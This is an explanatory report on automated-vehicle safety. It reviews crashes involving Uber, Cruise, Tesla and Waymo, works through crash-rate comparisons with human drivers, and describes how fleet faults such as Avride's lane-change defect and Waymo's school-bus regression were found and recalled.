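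If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, Uber's software deliberately waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the wait began. Uber said it wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and in this crash it was too late. This was a bad rule because braking hard can still reduce the speed of an unavoidable collision, which makes it less likely to kill someone.

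### Rerunning the Tempe crash

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, without the delay the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph with those limits, or at 20 to 25 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, which she would have been considerably more likely to survive. The delay therefore made the crash worse, but the wrong predictions in the preceding four seconds did more to cause it.

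The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on and 20 variations of the woman's movement. Braking gave her time to move clear in 17 of the simulations, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

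These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set braking priorities so that both systems could run together.

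Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But it contained several changes, so the rerun can't show which of them mattered. Uber had also made those changes with this crash in mind, so to find out whether it had fixed the general problem, it would need to test the software on many other pedestrians who vary in speed, clothing and what they carry.

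### The safety driver nobody was watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

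Video from the car made the woman look harder to see than she was. She appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact. Four days later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres. That driver knew where to look, but the distance was far greater than an attentive operator would have needed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

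The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

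Uber also knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. It trained operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but Uber had not corrected the software.

A simulation or track test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road would very likely have exposed the prediction fault, because the fault was part of the design and is directly visible in the logs. A live monitor of the operator's gaze would almost certainly have detected that she was looking away, since she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same street 23 minutes earlier. It is less certain that an alarm would have kept her attentive. A runtime monitor could also have raised an alarm when the object's label kept changing, but one crash can't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise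 in ordinary traffic.

### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024) reports that it then moved again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

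Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had misidentified both its own position and the part of the car that hit her (Carrier Management, 2024). The software had classified the event as a side collision, so the car began to pull over (Fortune, 2024). Pulling over can be reasonable after a scrape with another vehicle, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

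The investigators could not establish what Cruise's remote assistants had seen that evening. Companies should therefore record what appears on the assistants' screens as well as what the car's sensors detect.

A track test in which a dummy ended up under the car would probably have exposed this fault. But the developer would first have had to think of testing what the car does after a collision.

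A simpler safeguard would keep the car still after any collision until a human has checked around and under it. This would very probably have prevented the dragging, because the car had registered a collision and the rule wouldn't require it to identify what kind. It would not have prevented the first impact, and it would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor scrapes. This trade-off is usually worthwhile on a slow city street, but a freeway may need a different rule.

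### What Cruise left out

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators without explaining what it showed. In some of those meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and staff did not tell them what they had missed.

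*Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the review drew on interviews with 88 employees and contractors and more than 200,000 documents. The review blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The criticism of Cruise is more convincing because Cruise paid the firm, but the report doesn't clear General Motors, because it leaves those discussions out.

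In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, as well as a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its chief executive had already resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

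No driving test could have caught the disclosure failure, but a written report of every movement the car made, including those after the first impact, would have made the omission much harder.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and introduced a monitor that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor works and whether its warnings give drivers enough time to react.

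NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common problems such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash.

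Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. There may be more than nine, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for such crashes.

Nine crashes can show that a monitor sometimes fails, but to estimate its failure rate, investigators also need to know how often it gave a timely warning and how many miles people drove with the system on. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA requested monthly mileage, the monitor's alarm thresholds, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. NHTSA also asked how long the monitor takes to detect an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long after that the driver gets an alert.

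NHTSA also asks about how Tesla presents the system to drivers. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. In the letter, the agency also quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. One is Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch the road in fog.

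Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In early December the inquiry was still open, and there was no public sign of a recall.

Tesla could have tested the monitor by replaying recordings of glare, fog and dust and measuring how early each alert came. Such a test would probably have revealed the late warnings, though NHTSA has not yet reached a final conclusion. The evidence that a better monitor would have prevented the crashes is weaker, because Tesla's estimate covers only three of them and the driver would still have had to respond. Radar might have detected vehicles that the cameras missed. NHTSA has asked for records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but it has not shown that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

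### Katy: a driver who overrode the system

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

The recorded data, however, showed that the driver had switched FSD on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla had published a similar account four days after the crash, and the NTSB's preliminary findings of 15 July supported it. Prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy.

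These findings are strong evidence that the car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal, not because of the software. They don't show whether he pressed it deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious, because pedal data alone can't distinguish between these. The NTSB expects to publish its final report, with the probable cause, between mid-2027 and mid-2028. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

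If the preliminary findings hold, better tests of the driving software would not have prevented this crash. A monitor that limited acceleration when a driver floored the pedal on a residential street, or a camera that detected an unconscious driver, might have prevented it. Both suggestions are speculative because no published rerun of the crash has tested them. A limit on acceleration could also stop a driver from escaping danger.

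The Katy crash also shows why a report that a system was "engaged" doesn't establish that it caused a crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identify further deaths from federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Without data on the pedals, steering and alerts, outsiders can't tell whether those crashes were more like the one in Katy or the ones in the visibility inquiry.

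## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Investigating single crashes can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people do. That takes crash rates that count the same kinds of crashes for both. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers judged 308 of these too minor for a person to report to the police. Without them, Waymo's rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Including them raises Waymo's rate to 7.4, almost twice the human rate.

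### Making the comparison fair

The human and robotaxi crash rates should come from the same roads and years. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in this period, so the human figures have to leave out freeway crashes and freeway miles. Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their city average is 3 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

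The crashes being compared also have to be equally severe. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car to the federal regulator, even the car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone. Researchers can correct for this difference by removing the automated cars' trivial crashes or by raising the human count to include unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, 100 recorded injury crashes represent about 147 actual ones (100 / 0.68).

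A less obvious mistake is to compare a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with a human rate that counts crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, yet it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo points out that in the United States in 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The second figure is the right benchmark for a fleet.

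Most comparisons count every crash a car was involved in, regardless of fault, including those it could not have avoided. In June 2026, for example, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Human drivers also get hit while waiting at lights, so the rule treats human drivers and robotaxis alike. The count also includes crashes in which a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the driver behind gets the blame.

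### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger carried out their study at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. They started with the federal crash reports and narrowed them down:

1. The 1,692 reports included many updates and duplicates, and described 977 separate incidents.
2. The researchers removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or did not involve the automation. Two more had too little information. This left 736 crashes.
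3. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.
4. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 the Waymo had no human driver.

Waymo's 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

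Chance affects a count as small as 64. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A 95% interval follows in four steps:

1. The standard deviation is about √64 = 8 crashes, which is 12.5% of 64.
2. On a logarithmic scale, the margin is 1.96 × 0.125 = 0.245, and e^0.245 = 1.28.
3. Dividing and multiplying 64 by 1.28 gives 50 to 82 crashes, or 1.00 to 1.64 per million miles.
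4. Dividing by the human rate of 4.06 gives 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 60% to 75% lower.

The human count is so large that its own random error hardly matters.

The interval doesn't cover mistakes in judging which crashes a person would report. The researchers were sure about only 25 of the 64 and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate, so to erase the reduction, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor, or nearly half. They also found that the police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the rest. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, which is still 59% fewer than the 203 expected at the human rate.

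The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes. The same method gives a factor of about 4 there instead of 1.28, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to four times the human rate. In San Francisco, the interval runs from 4% to 56% fewer crashes. The human rate in Phoenix may be somewhat inflated because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

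Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers drove less than half of theirs there, but this difference did not distort the total. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes and a 67% reduction.

The reduction in injury crashes was larger, at 81%. Waymo's cars had 14, plus 7 in which nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If all 7 caused injuries, the reduction would still be 72%.

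The biggest differences were in the crashes a driver can most easily prevent. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. The study shows no improvement in crashes with cyclists, with 3 against an expected 2.5, but these numbers are very small.

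### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The human benchmark uses police records for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, for crashes with any injury, raises it to account for the 32% that people don't report.

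Waymo's headline figures are for crashes avoided, which nobody can count directly, but the number of crashes that happened can be calculated from them. Dividing the number avoided by the reduction gives the number expected, which for injury crashes is 841 / 0.8212 = 1,024. Subtracting the 841 avoided leaves 183 that happened.

| Type of crash | Avoided | Reduction | Expected at the human rate | Happened |
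|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82.12% | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 357 | 81.68% | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 94.82% | 58 | 3 |

With 183 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The benchmark's correction for unreported crashes affects the estimate more. Without it, human drivers would be expected to have 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate that assumes at least one injured person per crash, and it would drop to about 513 without the correction.

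The 95% figure comes from three crashes, so its interval is wide, from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. Waymo's figures imply only one such crash in the Phoenix area, but a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo there in 2025, and the Scottsdale crash left the SUV's driver with injuries that Waymo reported as serious. At least one of these crashes is therefore missing from the count, either because Waymo did not yet have the police report or because the police rated the injury as less severe.

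Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers use the same basic method. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The next covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. Peer review makes the method more credible, but each later analysis includes the miles in the previous one, so the later results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. The IIHS study is better confirmation because its authors made their own judgments about the crashes, although they used Waymo's mileage and many of the same crash reports.

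### Who caused the crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. In two, the Waymo touched nothing, and in the other four, the fault was mixed or unclear.

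One of the four happened in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school during drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 mph, and that a human could not have slowed as much. But the crash was 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mph limit, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly before braking. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

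Waymo's comparison excludes the most serious mistake in the review. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. The contact requirement matches police data, which don't list vehicles that nothing touched, but it leaves out harm that a badly placed car causes to others without contact.

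These accounts come mainly from Waymo's own reports, which may present its cars favorably. The high share of crashes from behind could also mean that Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise people. The rates suggest this effect isn't large, since Waymo's analysis shows 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. But this is the smallest reduction Waymo reports among the common types of injury crash, so needless braking still deserves attention.

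### Why other companies have no crash rate

Calculating a crash rate requires both crash counts and mileage, and Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, of the crashes a person would probably have reported, 50 involved Cruise cars and 10 involved Zoox cars, including cars with a human supervisor. Zoox's 10 crashes would be 5 per million miles, worse than human drivers, if its cars had driven 2 million miles, but 1 per million, better than Waymo, if they had driven 10 million.

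Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But its robotaxi service was small, and Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't sort the crashes by severity as the IIHS researchers did. Over roughly the same months as the Waymo review, Zoox had five crashes with reported injuries and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, had two. In one May Mobility crash, the car hit a fire hydrant because the safety driver had fallen asleep with his hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering itself.

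Baidu's Apollo Go service announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data from which to calculate a crash rate. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about automated cars crashing or having problems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apollo Go is as safe as Waymo or much less safe.

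Raw counts can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. In March 2026, Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* reported 60 Waymo incidents in Austin since June, but Waymo's analysis shows 84% fewer injury crashes there than would be expected at the human rate.

### Deaths in crashes with driverless cars

At least three fatal crashes in the United States have involved a car with no human driver. All three cars were Waymos:

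- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Waymo was among the vehicles hit in a multi-car crash that killed one person. NBC Bay Area describes it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, since Uber's test car in 2018 had a safety driver.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** An empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.
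- **Dallas, August 2026.** A human driver hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, as police told FOX 4, which covered the crash in *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

According to the accounts of the Tempe and Dallas crashes, someone other than the Waymo made the first mistake. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo was not directly responsible for the San Francisco or Tempe deaths.

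It is harder to say whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by the first two deaths and got one per 64 million miles. That is worse than the American average, which Zipper gives as one per 80 million. But Waymo's figure counts deaths in any crash involving one of its cars, while the average counts each death once across all traffic, and a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. The IIHS data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles, which is a higher rate than Waymo's.

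At the same human rate, Waymo's 271 million miles by June 2026 would have included about six fatal crashes, but there were two. If Waymo were no better than human drivers, two or fewer fatal crashes would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the human rate covers whole urban areas, including faster roads where crashes are more likely to be fatal.

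Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. As calculated earlier, even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove much. Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total, though a growing fleet would shorten this.

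### Other objections

**Waymo supplies much of the data.** Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published later, answers part of his complaint. It still relied on Waymo's mileage, but Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to erase the 68% reduction. Waymo could also have failed to report crashes, but the law requires it to report them, and the other people in a serious crash would probably notice if it didn't. A regular audit of the mileage would be more convincing than either argument.

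**Waymo chooses where it drives.** Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have mostly used streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has the mileage data needed to correct for this difference.

The choice of area makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS region includes Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the conditions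 its cars face, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 90% as exact. For all cities together, using the corrected IIHS rate lowers the estimated reduction from 82% to about 69%.

**There are few freeway miles.** This objection is correct. None of these results cover freeways, and Waymo says it has too little freeway driving for a comparison. A good record on city streets doesn't show that a car will stop safely at freeway speeds.

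Waymo's cars are newer than average, and newer cars have better brakes and crash protection, so some of the benefit could come from the vehicle. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

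Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 75%. It would be 66% if the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones. Empty cars therefore explain some of the difference, but not most of it. The fall in airbag deployments doesn't depend on whether the cars carry passengers.

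**An update could make the cars worse.** Koopman would restart the mileage count after each major update, because a long record mostly reflects old software. As a rough check, Waymo's cars had about 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and about 61 in the next 100.6 million. The rate fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the cars got worse. This six-month average could still hide a bad update that Waymo fixed within a week.

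Zipper argues that robotaxis would add traffic because people like the comfort and privacy enough to pay extra, so deaths might not fall even if each mile were safer. Waymo answers that crashes would rise only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%. That understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. The threshold for deaths would be lower if Waymo's reduction in deaths per mile turned out to be much smaller.

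**Dangerous driving doesn't always end in a crash.** In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. It hit nobody, so the incident doesn't appear in any crash rate. The NTSB reports that the local school district had recorded several such incidents since the start of the school year. Human drivers do this too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. But vehicles in a fleet can share a fault and repeat it at every stopped school bus, where a child could be crossing.

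Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking in Waymo and Zoox cars has injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Operators should therefore publish counts of traffic violations and non-collision injuries alongside crashes, with the mileage for each. For violations involving school buses, the number of stopped buses the cars encounter would be a better denominator than miles.

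## Finding and correcting faults across a fleet

An operator that collects records of near misses and traffic violations from all its cars can often find a shared fault before anyone gets hurt. It then has to work out the cause, change the software without breaking something else, and show that the change worked.

### Early signs of a fault

A fault can show up in a fleet's driving long before it causes a crash. Suppose a fleet's cars enter closed lanes ten times a month, and one entry in 200 ends in a crash. The first crash will come after 20 months on average, but operators could find the fault within days by tracking the entries. Operators therefore count near misses, hard braking and traffic violations as well as crashes. A safety indicator is a count of this kind with a limit attached, such as a maximum of two illegal passes per 10,000 stopped school buses.

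Some increases are due to chance. If a fleet averages two illegal passes a month, chance alone would produce nine or more about once in 4,000 months, so nine is a good reason to investigate. But a company that tracks 200 such indicators in ten cities makes 2,000 comparisons a month and would get a false alarm of this size about every two months.

Engineers also group events by what the car did, the type of road and the software version. Similar events that first appear with a new version suggest that the update caused the fault. The operator needs records from outside the car too, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't log that it entered one. For example, the operator can compare the cars' positions with the road authority's list of closures.

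### What US companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and an amendment narrowed it in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies if the car's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For automated driving systems, companies also file monthly reports on less serious crashes if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Minor crashes below that threshold no longer have to be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't show that crashes became rarer.

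The order does not cover near misses, mileage, or traffic violations that don't lead to a crash. NHTSA's first inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, opened in October 2025, therefore began with media reports (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA needed only a single crash report to open an inquiry (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026).

In many reported crashes, someone else hit the automated car. In slides on automated-vehicle crashes, NHTSA (2026) counted 303 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and the other vehicle hit the automated one in 285 of them. A group of crashes in which automated cars move into other vehicles is therefore unusual.

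### Avride: a fault that crash reports revealed

NHTSA found such a group of crashes at Avride, whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber. On 6 May 2026 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26003, the first stage of a defect investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. NHTSA staff reviewed video of each crash. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes.

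In June NHTSA asked for more data. Avride reviewed the crashes together with its records of disengagements and near misses, and on 19 August it filed a recall of 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could steer towards a vehicle in the next lane with so little warning that the operator might not have time to prevent a collision. In its filing, Avride put the number of incidents behind the inquiry at 21, not 16, and did not explain the difference.

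By then Avride had made the repair. Between January and March it released three updates that restricted lane changes, and the last had reached every affected car by 27 April, nine days before the inquiry opened. A company that owns its whole fleet can often finish a software repair before it files the recall. The filing is still useful because outsiders can learn from it what was wrong, and the regulator gets a specific claim to check.

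There is little public evidence that this repair worked. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes one of the 16 crashes, a February collision with a pickup truck during a lane change at 2 mph. Avride had released the first of the three updates by then, though that car may not have received it. Avride responded to the inquiry by saying that its incidents per mile had steadily declined, according to The Machine Record, but outsiders can't check this without the mileage. The recall covers only sideways movements, while the inquiry also includes failures to brake for vehicles and objects ahead.

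### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's timeline:

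- **Mid-September:** Waymo deployed the August software broadly.
- **22 September:** In the first known case, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past it. Waymo's own monitoring picked this up.
- **October:** Engineers who were looking into a rise in such events found the cause.
- **30 October:** A safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** The fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages.
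- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Engineers call a fault like this a regression, meaning that a change has broken something that used to work. Regression testing reruns the old tests on every new version. Tests of the prediction software alone might well have missed this fault, because it arose from how the rest of the system used the new predictions. The test scenarios also had to continue after the car stopped, since the error often came later, and there had to be enough of them. If a fault appears at one stopped bus in 50, 20 scenarios will miss it about two times in three. Engineers need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

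A staged release gives new software to a few cars first, which limits the harm from faults that the tests missed, but it may not reveal a rare fault. Waymo's 12 citations came over 51 days, or about one every four days in a fleet of roughly 3,000. If 150 cars had used the software for a week, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 8%. Counting every illegal pass would have made the fault easier to detect. If illegal passes were ten times as common as citations, the chance of seeing at least one would have been about 56%.

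The fix did not end the violations. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official noted that Austin's school district had cited 19 violations in a letter to Waymo. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In one of the January cases, a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer, which a change to the driving software alone might not have prevented.

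The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when pupils get on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The later violations make that look like the wrong decision. A pause would have sent some passengers to human drivers, who crash more often, but it would have protected the children even if the fixes failed.

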